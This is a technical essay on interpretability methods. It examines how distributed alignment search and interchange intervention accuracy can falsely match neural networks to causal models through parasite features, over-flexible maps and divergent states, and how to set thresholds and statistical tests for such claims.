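In their view, a good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child has learned A as a general procedure, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down too. A map that picks out structures that play no part in how the system works is unlikely to support such a prediction. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who successfully used variables located with linear maps to predict how language models behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

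This requirement is sensible, but it must be more specific to help compare two networks. If A and a rival algorithm both solve the task, both predict the right answer for arrows. N1 and N2 succeeding with arrows is therefore evidence that they have general solutions, but not that they have the same one. To tell the algorithms apart, the researcher must keep each fitted map fixed and check A's predictions about *swaps* on the new kind of input.

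Geiger and colleagues also find it somewhat reassuring that the maps are hard to find, and state that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. But RevNets failed only on the algorithm that stores the first object, and did very well on A itself.

They add that the right restriction on maps may depend on the kind of system and the task. This is reasonable for explaining one network, but it is a problem for comparing two, because N1 and N2 might get maps of different capacity.

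### Maps of different capacity

Suppose that N2's IIA in the invented running example had been 0.62 with a rotation instead of 0.91. The researcher suspects that N2 stores the comparisons non-linearly, tries an eight-layer RevNet and gets 0.96. N1's IIA with a rotation is still 0.93. Both scores are above 0.90, but much of N2's score may come from the RevNet, because a RevNet of that size can also reach a high IIA on networks that have learned nothing.

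If the map can only be a rotation, N2 could compute both comparisons and still fail the test. Geiger and colleagues mention that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, which no rotation can separate. N2 might do something similar. Restricting the maps can hide a variable that the network uses, but without a restriction the test is trivial. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

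Fitting every map in a range of complexities to both networks avoids having to choose one in advance. In the invented variant, the results might be:

| Map | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 1-layer RevNet | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4-layer RevNet | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 8-layer RevNet | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A researcher would call the networks equivalent if they reported only the bottom row, but different if they reported only the top row. The full curves show that the conclusion depends on the map, and where in the table it changes. They don't show whether N2 stores the comparisons in a complicated form or the larger RevNets compute them, but they do show that the researcher needs to answer this question. It would be much less pressing if both curves were already high at the top of the table.

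It also helps to plot a curve for each rival algorithm. In the and-or experiment, the two curves would start at 1.00 and about 0.75 for one network, and at 1.00 and about 0.65 for the other. Each pair would meet at the RevNet end, so only the simple end would show which algorithm each network learned.

Matching the capacities of two alignment maps exactly is hard. IIA rises with a RevNet's width, its depth and the number of coordinates per variable, and a RevNet of a given size may fit one network more easily than another. IIA also depends on how the maps are trained. For the two smallest Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues needed higher numerical precision and a different learning rate before the maps would converge. They also saw maps stay at a low IIA for a long time and then improve suddenly. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss was flat from about step 4,000 to step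 6,000 before it dropped. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have recorded a failure, so the maps for both networks should be trained for the same large number of steps.

Researchers who used probes had a similar debate about how powerful a probe should be. Some proposed measuring the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy, the counterpart of these curves. Others proposed controlling for memorisation, or preferring probes that allow a short description of the data. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate was never resolved, and they offer no principled rule for alignment maps either.

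They lean towards linear maps because, in their IOI experiments, the rotation's IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely than the RevNets' did, but they say they can't justify this preference formally. The rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a rotation may also learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* shows experimentally that linear maps can also link causally unrelated features into an apparent variable.

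## Does restricting the maps to linear ones solve the problem?

Restricting the maps to linear ones rules out the lookup tables that unrestricted maps allow, but it doesn't rule out every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues use a thought experiment about English grammar to illustrate what can still go wrong.

A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". We can assume that some direction in its hidden state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We can then copy the model and add one neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. No later layer uses this neuron, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Even so, a linear map can make the copy appear to follow an absurd rule, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

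We can check this with invented numbers. Let $g$ be the value of the gender neuron and $n$ the position along the number direction, with $n = -1$ for singular subjects and $n = +1$ for plural ones. The model produces a plural verb when $n > 0$. "The man" is $(g, n) = (-1, -1)$ and "the woman" is $(1, -1)$. The map sends $(g, n)$ to $(g,\ n - g)$, so "the man" becomes $(-1, 0)$ and "the woman" becomes $(1, -2)$. To swap "gender" from the woman into the man, we copy the first coordinate and get $(1, 0)$. Undoing the map gives $g = 1$ and $n = 0 + 1 = 1$, so the next verb is "are", as the absurd rule predicts.

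The gender neuron still has no effect on anything. The swap works because the map holds $n - g$ fixed, so changing $g$ changes $n$ by the same amount. This is a parasite feature, an apparent variable that an alignment map creates by combining a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that affects outputs.

### When is a linear map enough?

Directions that separate inputs without affecting the task may be common in real models, even though nobody adds inert neurons to them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a pretrained model in which a linear probe can detect the moral framing of a prompt, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

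Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can match a network exactly to a causal model with one true-or-false variable under three conditions:

1. **Steering:** there is a direction along which moving the hidden state far enough one way gives the output for "true", and far enough the other way gives the output for "false".
2. **Discrimination:** there is a direction that separates the inputs for which the variable is true from those for which it is false.
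3. **Sufficient separation:** the two directions are not parallel, and the inputs within each class lie close together compared with the distance between the classes.

The third condition concerns how strongly the map amplifies differences. Let $k$ be how far a swap moves the state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminating direction (1 in the example above). If the source and base belong to different classes, $k$ must be large enough to carry the state past the steering threshold from wherever it starts. If they belong to the same class, $k$ must be small enough that the minor differences between them don't change the output. So we need

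$$\frac{m + t}{2d} \;<\; k \;<\; \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}}$$

Here $t$ is the steering threshold, $m$ is the furthest any natural state lies along the steering direction, and $2d$ is the minimum distance between the classes. The gap is the smallest distance from a natural state to the threshold, and the spread is the largest difference within a class. A linear map can have any $k$, so a suitable map exists whenever the left-hand side is smaller than the right. The proof doesn't require the network to connect the two directions.

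A rotation has less freedom than a general linear map because it reads from and writes to the same direction. If it joins $g$ and $n$ at 45 degrees, a swap moves $n$ by only half the difference in $g$. In the example, $n$ would go from −1 to 0, which is not enough for a plural verb. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and +3 instead, $n$ would reach 2 and the rotation would succeed. Restricting the maps to rotations is therefore safer, but it does not eliminate the problem. The theorem for rotations has stricter conditions: $d$ itself must exceed $m + t$, and the spread within each class must be small along both directions.

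The linear restriction does exclude some imitations. One is the relabelling that made the earlier circuit with $D_1$ (left pair equal) and $D_2$ (the answer) match A exactly. Suppose that two neurons store $D_1$ and $D_2$ as +1 or −1, and consider two swaps of $Y_1$:

- from source $(-1, 1)$ into base $(1, 1)$, where A predicts that the answer changes from True to False
- from source $(-1, -1)$ into base $(1, -1)$, where A predicts that it changes from False to True

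The difference between source and base is the same in both cases, so any linear swap moves both bases by the same amount. It can't lower $D_2$ in one case and raise it in the other. Linear maps therefore offer some protection when a variable's effect depends on the rest of the input, but less when the effect is constant, such as adding ten to a sum.

### Gender, verbs and the carried one

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in two pretrained models. Besides rotations, they used maps that rotate the whole hidden state and then apply an invertible linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates. Each swap copied one coordinate. This setup is only slightly more flexible than the usual form of DAS.

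The first experiment tested the gender-to-verb rule on pythia-1b. The researchers fitted the maps on 400 sentence pairs, tested them on 50 new pairs, and made each swap at the subject's last token. All the subjects were singular, so the model normally favours "is" for both men and women. The score was therefore the change in its preference between singular and plural verbs, on a logarithmic scale. The maps with the extra linear step produced strong effects across layers and generally did better than rotations.

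Results from two other models suggest that rotations can also find parasites. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best score was 2.83 with the extra step and 2.03 without it. A score of 2.83 means the intended verb form became about 17 times as likely relative to the other. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation scored 2.53 and the more flexible map scored 2.46. Sutter and colleagues leave open why rotations did so well there, but since English has no such rule, a parasite seems the most likely explanation.

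The second experiment is more worrying because a researcher might well propose the variable it tests. The variable comes from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, in which a model adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a ten because the final digits add up to more than 9, while 18 + 11 = 29 requires no carry. Replacing the first sum's "carry-one" value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations can't align it with the carry-one variable. With the extra two-dimensional linear step, the alignment succeeds. A researcher who stopped here could easily conclude that Llama stores the carry and that rotations are too restrictive to find it.

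### Is the carry-one match real?

To test this conclusion, Sutter and colleagues kept the same setup but required the carry to change the answer by $n$ instead of ten, for every $n$ from 1 to 9. The swaps had the required effect at least 96.6% of the time for each $n$, even though no sensible method of addition has a carry worth, for example, 7. If the map can make the carry worth any of these numbers, its success with ten is very weak evidence that Llama uses a carry.

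They also plotted how interventions changed the output. For each point in the plane of the two fitted coordinates, they moved the hidden state of a random test prompt to that point and recorded the change. Prompts with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the regions where the answer rose or fell by ten separated along the perpendicular diagonal. All the unmodified prompts lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer therefore changes along a different direction from the one that distinguishes the prompts. The plot for gender and verbs had the same structure.

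The control was the same kind of map fitted to genuine number agreement in pythia-1b, with a score of 4.3 at the best layer. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form, and the discriminating and steering directions were not at right angles. So this kind of map doesn't automatically produce the pattern in the other two plots, but one control on a different task can't show how reliably the plots identify parasites.

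Finally, they removed the two fitted coordinates from Llama's hidden state before running the remaining layers. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. A model that ignored the carry would get about 45% of sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to ten or more.

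According to the paper, language models can compensate for a missing component, so a small drop in accuracy after ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace. Finding a parasite also doesn't show that Llama has no carry variable, since Llama could store one non-linearly. Ablation can't test the gender-to-verb match because the model doesn't follow that rule.

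### An earlier dispute over misleading directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described a similar problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their "interpretability illusion" arises when a subspace combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but can't affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden neurons with values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is the third value plus twice the second. The first neuron is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and we replace the base's component along the diagonal between the first two neurons with the source's. The hidden state becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap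 produces the source's answer without changing the third neuron, which normally carries the number.

They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to fit one direction for the order of the names at each of two places. One was inside the MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream after that layer, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The score is the percentage by which a swap reduces the model's preference for the correct name. A score above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.

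| What the researcher swaps | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole component slightly strengthens the correct answer. In the residual stream, the effect survives both changes. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything, so the test there removed what the three main name-copying attention heads don't read. An effective direction could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. The paper recommends searching for variables in the residual stream, because everything the model computes at that position has to pass through it.

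Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In the copying network, even the third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct answer, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Its direction overlaps with combinations of neurons that cancel out in the output. After removing that overlap, the swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues conclude that a genuine representation can have a disconnected part, because a network's activity need not be limited to what later layers use.

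They also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. The percentage score can also be high when little has changed. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%. In a second experiment, on recalling facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and didn't test it on others. This criticism doesn't apply to the name task, which they tested on sentences with new names and templates. The low rate of changed answers isn't decisive, since Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often share a task, and three effects of this size would together reverse the answer.

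Makelov and colleagues show that an intervention can succeed through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The reply shows that a large disconnected part isn't enough to identify such a case. This objection doesn't undermine the comparison with the whole component, but *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction belongs to the variable. Even the apparently faithful residual direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream.

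Parasite features don't need a disconnected direction, because the network may use the discriminating direction for something else, as a language model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues avoid Wu and colleagues' counterexample by objecting that the two directions are causally unrelated, but they use that term informally and offer only conditions they believe are generally sufficient. English grammar is reason enough to call the directions for gender and verb number unrelated, but for the carry-one variable the case depends on the tests above.

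### Hidden states outside the normal range

A swap mixes two hidden states, so the result may be a state that no input produces. For example, if all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a state outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods, including the version of DAS used on Alpaca. In each case, the states after intervention differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other.

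Such divergence is usually harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave unused. In one constructed network, a positive total from three units means class A, and natural inputs of class A activate only the first or second unit. An intervention meant to turn class B into class A succeeds on one input by activating the third unit alone. This produces the predicted output, but not through the mechanism that natural inputs use. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so testing swaps in several contexts can reveal the problem.

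Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a term to DAS training that pulls each swapped state towards the average of natural states with the intended variable values. On artificial data, training with this term alone cut the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Alignments with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. But they have no general method for deciding which divergence is harmful, and they warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

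Parasite features can also pass a check for divergence. In the grammar example, swapping "gender" from the woman into the man produces the state $(1, 1)$, which is the state for "the women". The model reaches this state naturally, but not from a sentence about one man. The reverse swap gives $n = -3$, well outside the normal range, so checking swaps in both directions would catch this parasite, though a subtler one could pass both checks.

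### Telling a used variable from an imitated one

Suppose that the invented networks N1 and N2 had learned two-digit addition instead of hierarchical equality. N1 computes a carry and uses it. N2 gets its answers some other way, but one direction in its hidden state happens to separate sums with a carry from sums without one, and another changes the answer by ten. With the extra linear step, their IIAs are again 0.93 and 0.91, so both pass and the researcher wrongly concludes that both compute a carry. If the map fitted to N1 has found its real variable, these checks should give different results:

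| Check | N1 | N2 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the fitted coordinates | Accuracy falls | Accuracy barely changes | N1 may compensate for the loss |
| Plot outcomes over the fitted coordinates | The difference between prompts is also what changes the answer | Prompts differ along one direction and answers change along another | It is hard to plot more than two coordinates |
| Compare swapped states with natural ones | Swapped states tend to stay close | Some swapped states may lie far away | Divergence can be harmless, and a parasite can land on a natural state |

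Testing for an impossible effect, such as a carry worth 7, wouldn't distinguish the two networks. N1 also has a direction that separates carries and probably has others that change its answers, so a linear map may be able to combine these directions in N1 too. If both networks pass this test, the map class is too permissive for either network's IIA to count as evidence of a carry.

The map fitted to N1 could be parasitic even though N1 has a real carry variable. DAS selects maps by whether they produce the right outputs, and a parasitic map may be easier to find. N1 would then fail the same checks as N2. A failed check is therefore evidence against the fitted map, not against the network. Before concluding that N1 and N2 work differently, the researcher should try other layers and more restricted maps on both networks to see whether either has an alignment that passes.

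## Where should the threshold for declaring a match be set?

In the running example, N1 and N2 passed because their IIAs of 0.93 and 0.91 were above 0.90, a value that the researcher picked without giving a reason. There is no agreed value to pick. In their 2026 comparison of metrics, Méloux and colleagues observe that researchers lack even an agreed general metric for whether a high-level explanation is valid, and published studies reach their verdicts in very different ways:

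| Study | What counted as a match |
|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues (2021) | Every swap succeeds within some subset of the examples, and the study reports the size of the largest such subset |
| Wu and colleagues (2023) | The best IIA reaches the network's task accuracy of 0.85 |
| Grant and colleagues (2025) | No fixed value; recurrent networks with IIAs of 0.95 and 0.99 counted as consistent with the causal model |
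| *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) | No single value; the study reports the share of inputs explained at IIAs of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 |
| Méloux and colleagues (2026) | An error of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for an incorrect one |

Some of this variety is reasonable, because the same IIA can be strong evidence in one experiment and almost none in another.

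### Interventions that change nothing

If each equality in the task holds half the time, half of all single-variable swaps should leave A's answer unchanged, and a network can pass these tests even if swaps have no effect on its output.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 interventions are of this kind and that N1 and N2 pass them all. N1's 70 failures and N2's 90 are then all among the other 500, the swaps that should change the answer. N1 succeeds on 430 of those (86%) and N2 on 410 (82%).

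These scores also need a baseline. If the chosen coordinates already hold the final answer, swapping them makes the network give the source input's answer, which matches A's prediction half the time, whether or not A predicts a change.

| What the swap does | A predicts no change | A predicts a change | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Copies the source's answer | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
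| Swap in N1 | 100% | 86% | 0.93 |
| Swap in N2 | 100% | 82% | 0.91 |

Both kinds of swap are worth scoring. Swaps that should change the answer show whether the coordinates matter, and the others show whether swapping the coordinates has side effects.

The mix of swaps also determines how much a threshold demands. If A predicts no change for a share $u$ of the swaps and the network passes all of those, then an IIA of 0.90 requires a success rate on the rest of only

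$$\frac{0.90 - u}{1 - u}$$

This is 80% when $u$ is 0.5, 50% when $u$ is 0.8, and zero when $u$ is 0.9. So a researcher who reports an IIA without $u$ hasn't said how hard the test was.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues called a swap "impactful" if it changes the causal model's output. They counted a subset of examples as a match only if it included at least one impactful swap, and they reported success rates for individual locations in the network on impactful swaps only. One impactful swap per subset is a weak requirement, but the success rates are needed to judge whether N1 and N2 are equivalent.

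### Baselines that include the search

The score with no intervention is a baseline for a badly chosen map. But distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a good map, and it can find one that scores well even when the network does not implement the causal model. The researcher can measure this effect by repeating the whole procedure in cases where it ought to fail.

One such case is an untrained network of the same architecture, which Sutter and colleagues found can score almost as well as a trained one when the map is flexible. Another is a deliberately wrong algorithm. It should solve the task, so that the network's accuracy doesn't count against it, but disagree with A on many swaps. If the two algorithms disagree on a share $d$ of the swaps, a network can match at most one of them on each of those swaps, so its two IIAs sum to at most $2 - d$. Both can reach 0.90 only if $d$ is 0.20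 or less. This limit holds if the researcher makes the same swaps for both algorithms. If each algorithm gets its own fitted map, the network's outputs may differ between the two tests, and both IIAs can be high whatever $d$ is.

A researcher can also train a map on shuffled labels as a control. Researchers who use probes have a similar control. Geiger and colleagues trained each of their probes a second time on arbitrarily assigned labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the probe's ordinary accuracy. For hierarchical equality, the researcher could give each possible left pair of shapes a random True or False value, use it in place of $Y_1$ and fit a map to the resulting predictions. Each pair has to keep the same value throughout. If the researcher shuffled the labels afresh for each example, no map could do well on new swaps, and the control would only measure memorisation. Sutter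 and colleagues' carry worth 7 was a similar control.

A control like this may change little. In Geiger and colleagues' study, probes detected the variable almost everywhere in the network, and subtracting the control score did not qualitatively change that result. Interventions detected the variable in only a few places.

### The ceiling

Because a network's mistakes on the task lower its IIA, Wu and colleagues used task accuracy as the upper end of the scale in their charts, with the IIA for a random rotation as the lower end:

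$$\frac{\text{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Alpaca, the two-boundary model had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.86, with a floor of about 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.85. On a scale where the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, it scores about 1.03. The bracket-identity model had an IIA of 0.72, a floor of about 0.60 and the same ceiling, so it scores about 0.48. The two scores differ by about 0.55, although the raw IIAs differ by only 0.14.

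The score of 1.03 shows that task accuracy isn't a strict limit on IIA. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap can put the network into a better state than its own, correcting an answer it would otherwise have got wrong. They also note that a causal model which predicts the network's errors could reach an IIA of 1.00 at any level of task accuracy. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the pattern of IIAs across layers and positions correlated at 0.84 with the pattern in the main experiment, which suggests that Alpaca was using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

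N1 and N2 passed all 500 swaps that should change nothing, so they probably make few mistakes on the task and have a ceiling close to 1.00. When two networks differ in accuracy, keeping only the inputs that both get right also avoids rescaling their scores by different amounts.

### How precise are the two scores?

The researcher drew 1,000 interventions out of a much larger number, and another draw would have given slightly different scores. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent swaps, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

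$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This gives intervals of 0.914 to 0.946 for N1 and 0.892 to 0.928 for N2. N2's interval includes values below 0.90, so the experiment hasn't established that N2 passes. If N2's score stayed at 0.91, about 3,150 swaps would raise the lower end to 0.90. With the roughly 100 examples in Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice data, the interval around 0.91 would run from about 0.85 to 0.97.

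The formula gives too narrow an interval if the swaps reuse the same inputs. Geiger and colleagues made a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples, so each example appeared in about 2,000 pairs, and one unusual example could affect many results. In that case, the researcher should resample the examples rather than the pairs. The interval also leaves out variation between fits. Wu and colleagues reported the best of three fits for each map. If N1 gets three attempts and N2 gets ten, N2 has more chances to pass. Choosing the best layer by its test score has the same effect, which the researcher can avoid by scoring the chosen layer on fresh swaps.

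### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Finding no significant difference between the two scores doesn't by itself show that the networks are alike, because small samples make real differences hard to detect. For 93% and 91% on 1,000 swaps each, the usual test for two independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.10, which isn't significant at the 5% level. With only 100 swaps each, even 93% and 86% wouldn't differ significantly.

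N1 and N2 actually received the same swaps, so the appropriate test compares the number that only N1 failed with the number that only N2 failed. The result can be quite misleading:

- If their failures don't overlap, N1 alone fails 70 swaps and N2 alone fails 90. The difference isn't significant (p is about 0.11), although the networks agree on only 84% of swaps.
- If N2 fails wherever N1 does, N2 alone fails 20 and N1 alone fails none. This difference is highly significant, although the networks agree on 98%.

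So the test finds a difference between the networks that agree more.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual burden of proof, so the researcher has to show that two things are similar enough, as a manufacturer does when testing a generic drug against the original. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule this out. They rule it out if a 90% interval for the difference, which leaves 5% on each side, lies entirely within the margin. If we treat the two samples as independent, the interval for N1 and N2 runs from about 0 to 4 percentage points. The scores are equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, so a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could reach either conclusion.

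Even then, the test shows only that two scores are close, and networks with equal scores may have no failures in common. Applying the same reasoning to each network's distance from A is more useful. The threshold of 0.90 becomes a margin of 10 points below a perfect match. A network passes only if its whole interval is above 0.90 and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided and the researcher needs more swaps. N1 passes this test, and N2 is undecided.

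### Which failures can the average hide?

The 500 swaps that should change A's answer fall into four groups, depending on which variable changes and in which direction. Suppose there are 125 in each group, and the failures are distributed like this:

| Swap | N1's failures | N2's failures |
|---|---|---|
| $Y_1$ from True to False | 0 | 22 |
| $Y_1$ from False to True | 70 | 23 |
| $Y_2$ from True to False | 0 | 22 |
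| $Y_2$ from False to True | 0 | 23 |

N1 has the higher IIA, but it succeeds on only 44% of the swaps that turn the left pair from unequal to equal, which is no better than guessing. A describes three quarters of these swaps perfectly and fails on the rest. N2 succeeds on about 82% of every group. Ranking the networks by their worst group therefore reverses the order given by the average.

The score on the worst group is a compromise between IIA and the worst case over all interventions. The researcher has to choose the groups in advance, because among many small groups one will score low by chance.

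Grouping swaps by type of input also helps detect rare failures. Méloux and colleagues took a transformer that ranks the numbers in a list and tested an explanation of it containing one deliberate mistake, which showed only when the smallest number came first. In a random list of $\ell$ numbers, this happens with probability $1/\ell$. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of interventions needed to detect the mistake grew in proportion to $\ell$, roughly as they had calculated. That number depends on how rare the failure is and hardly at all on the size of the network. For N1 and N2, if a type of input makes up only 20 of the 1,000 swaps and the network passes all 20, its failure rate on that type could still be as high as about 14%. Drawing more swaps of that type would narrow this uncertainty with far fewer additional swaps than enlarging the whole sample.

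The range of inputs matters for the same reason. Méloux and colleagues tested a simulated gas against the ideal gas law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error in predicting pressure was about 0.02 at low density and close to 1 above roughly nine times that density, so an average over all densities would not describe the error in either range.

To also cover joint swaps of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the researcher can sample interventions as Méloux and colleagues do, drawing first how many variables to set, then which ones, and then their values. In hierarchical equality, reversing both comparisons at once leaves A's answer unchanged, so a network that responds to neither change passes. The joint swap is still worth including because a network that responds to only one of the changes will fail.

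### What a middling score may conceal

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ask whether an IIA of 70% means a causal model is mostly right or completely misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They used DAS to look for several causal models in each of the network's 12 layers. Some of these models keep one number separate until the end, and others add two of the numbers first. A "trivial" model that computes only the total scored perfectly in every layer.

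Each number could be located separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the total could be. In the layers between, every model except the trivial one was partly accurate, and $X + Y$ did better than the other two partial sums. The network seems to shift gradually from the separate numbers to the total, at different rates for different inputs.

To find out where each causal model holds, Pîslar and colleagues draw a graph with one node for each input. The link between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA is the average weight over all pairs. Two very different graphs can therefore have the same IIA:

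- The causal model is right about a subset of the inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both inputs are in that subset. For an IIA of 0.70, the subset must contain about 84% of the inputs, since $0.84^2$ is about 0.70.
- The successful 70% of swaps are scattered at random, and there is no large subset on which the model is fully right.

In the first case, A describes what the network does well, with exceptions that one could list, but in the second it may be a poor description on every input.

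Their method sorts the inputs by how well they are linked and adds them to a subset while the subset's average IIA stays above a chosen threshold. It then tries other causal models on the leftover inputs and assigns any that remain to the trivial model. The resulting combined causal model uses different intermediate variables on different inputs.

The clearest numbers come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not $X$ and $Y$)". In layer 10, each causal model on its own could cover all 64 possible inputs when the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.80. When the required IIA was 1.00, single models covered at most half of the inputs in the cases the paper describes, while one combination of two models covered 75% and another covered 88%. A researcher with a threshold of 0.80 would therefore have declared a match for any of these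 causal models, even though the single models described were exactly right on about half of the inputs at most.

The combined models may look somewhat better than they are, because the method selects inputs by the same swaps it then counts, and it counts swaps that should change nothing as successes. The subsets also needn't follow any rule a person could state, so a good combination doesn't prove that the network switches between two procedures. But the graphs would still be informative for N1 and N2. If both had an IIA of 0.70 because A held on 84% of the inputs for each, the two subsets might share only about two thirds of all inputs, and A would describe both networks only on those inputs.

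### Tests on systems with known answers

These choices would be easier if we knew how IIA behaves on systems whose correct explanation is known. Besides their ten larger systems, Méloux and colleagues built six small ones, each with a correct explanation and an incorrect one. They scored both explanations 100 times and counted the incorrect explanation as detected if the two sets of scores differed significantly.

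| Mistake in the explanation | Did IIA detect it? |
|---|---|
| It omits a variable that also affects the outcome | No |
| It treats two variables as inert, but they can change the output through a backup path | No |
| It has a wrong intermediate value, and a later step compensates | No |
| It claims that an intermediate variable affects the output, which it doesn't | Yes |
| It is wrong only about intermediate values that no natural input produces | Yes |
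| It claims that an intermediate variable doesn't affect the output, which it does | No |

The bottom two results are puzzling. A method that takes its values from natural runs shouldn't detect a mistake about values that never occur, whereas swapping the intermediate variable ought to expose the last mistake immediately. The count of two out of six probably depends on how IIA was implemented. The top three results follow from its definition, because IIA checks only the final answer and never disturbs the variables that the explanation ignores. In those cases, the correct and incorrect explanations get essentially the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

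The Causal Abstraction Error, the metric Méloux and colleagues propose, can score intermediate variables and disturbs ignored variables, and it detected all six. Evidence for using it on trained networks is still limited. The only neural network among the ten larger systems is a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a program, and at most two of the ten have any ignored variables to disturb.

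They also report that 30 interventions are enough to detect most mistakes, but 30 swaps may not be enough for N1. Each of their tests compares 100 repeated scores of a wrong explanation with 100 of a right one, and a researcher with one network has neither the repetitions nor a known right answer. With 30 swaps, N1's score would be uncertain by about 9 points either way.

The cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.15 have a similar limitation, because they were chosen after seeing the metrics' scores on the same systems. But leaving a gap between "valid" and "invalid" is sensible, and an interval that includes the threshold serves the same purpose.

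### A decision rule for N1 and N2

Suppose the researcher fixes the causal model, the map class, the groups and the margin in advance. Suppose also that the baselines, another invented result, all come out below 60% on swaps that should change the answer. The rule then gives:

| Requirement | N1 | N2 | Status of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow for the network's own mistakes | Ceiling near 1.00 | Ceiling near 1.00 | Established |
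| Clearly beat the baselines on swaps that should change the answer | 86%, passes | 82%, passes | Random rotations, untrained networks and rival algorithms are established; shuffled labels are a proposal |
| Have the whole 95% interval for IIA above 0.90 | 91.4% to 94.6%, passes | 89.2% to 92.8%, undecided | Standard statistics, but a proposal for IIA |
| Succeed on at least 80% of the swaps in the worst group | 44%, fails | About 82%, undecided | Proposal |

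The last requirement uses 80% because an IIA of 0.90 requires that much when half of the swaps should change nothing. N2 is undecided on this requirement because 125 swaps leave an uncertainty of nearly 7 percentage points either way. Both networks match A under the original rule. Applied to the same 1,000 results, the new rule shows that A is wrong about one kind of swap in N1 and that N2 needs more testing.

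### How much would a false match cost?

The values 0.90 and 80% are still choices, and they should depend on how the verdict will be used. A false match wastes some time if the researcher only wants to decide which network to study next, but it could leave a dangerous behaviour undetected if the researcher plans to skip a safety test on N2 because N1 has passed it.

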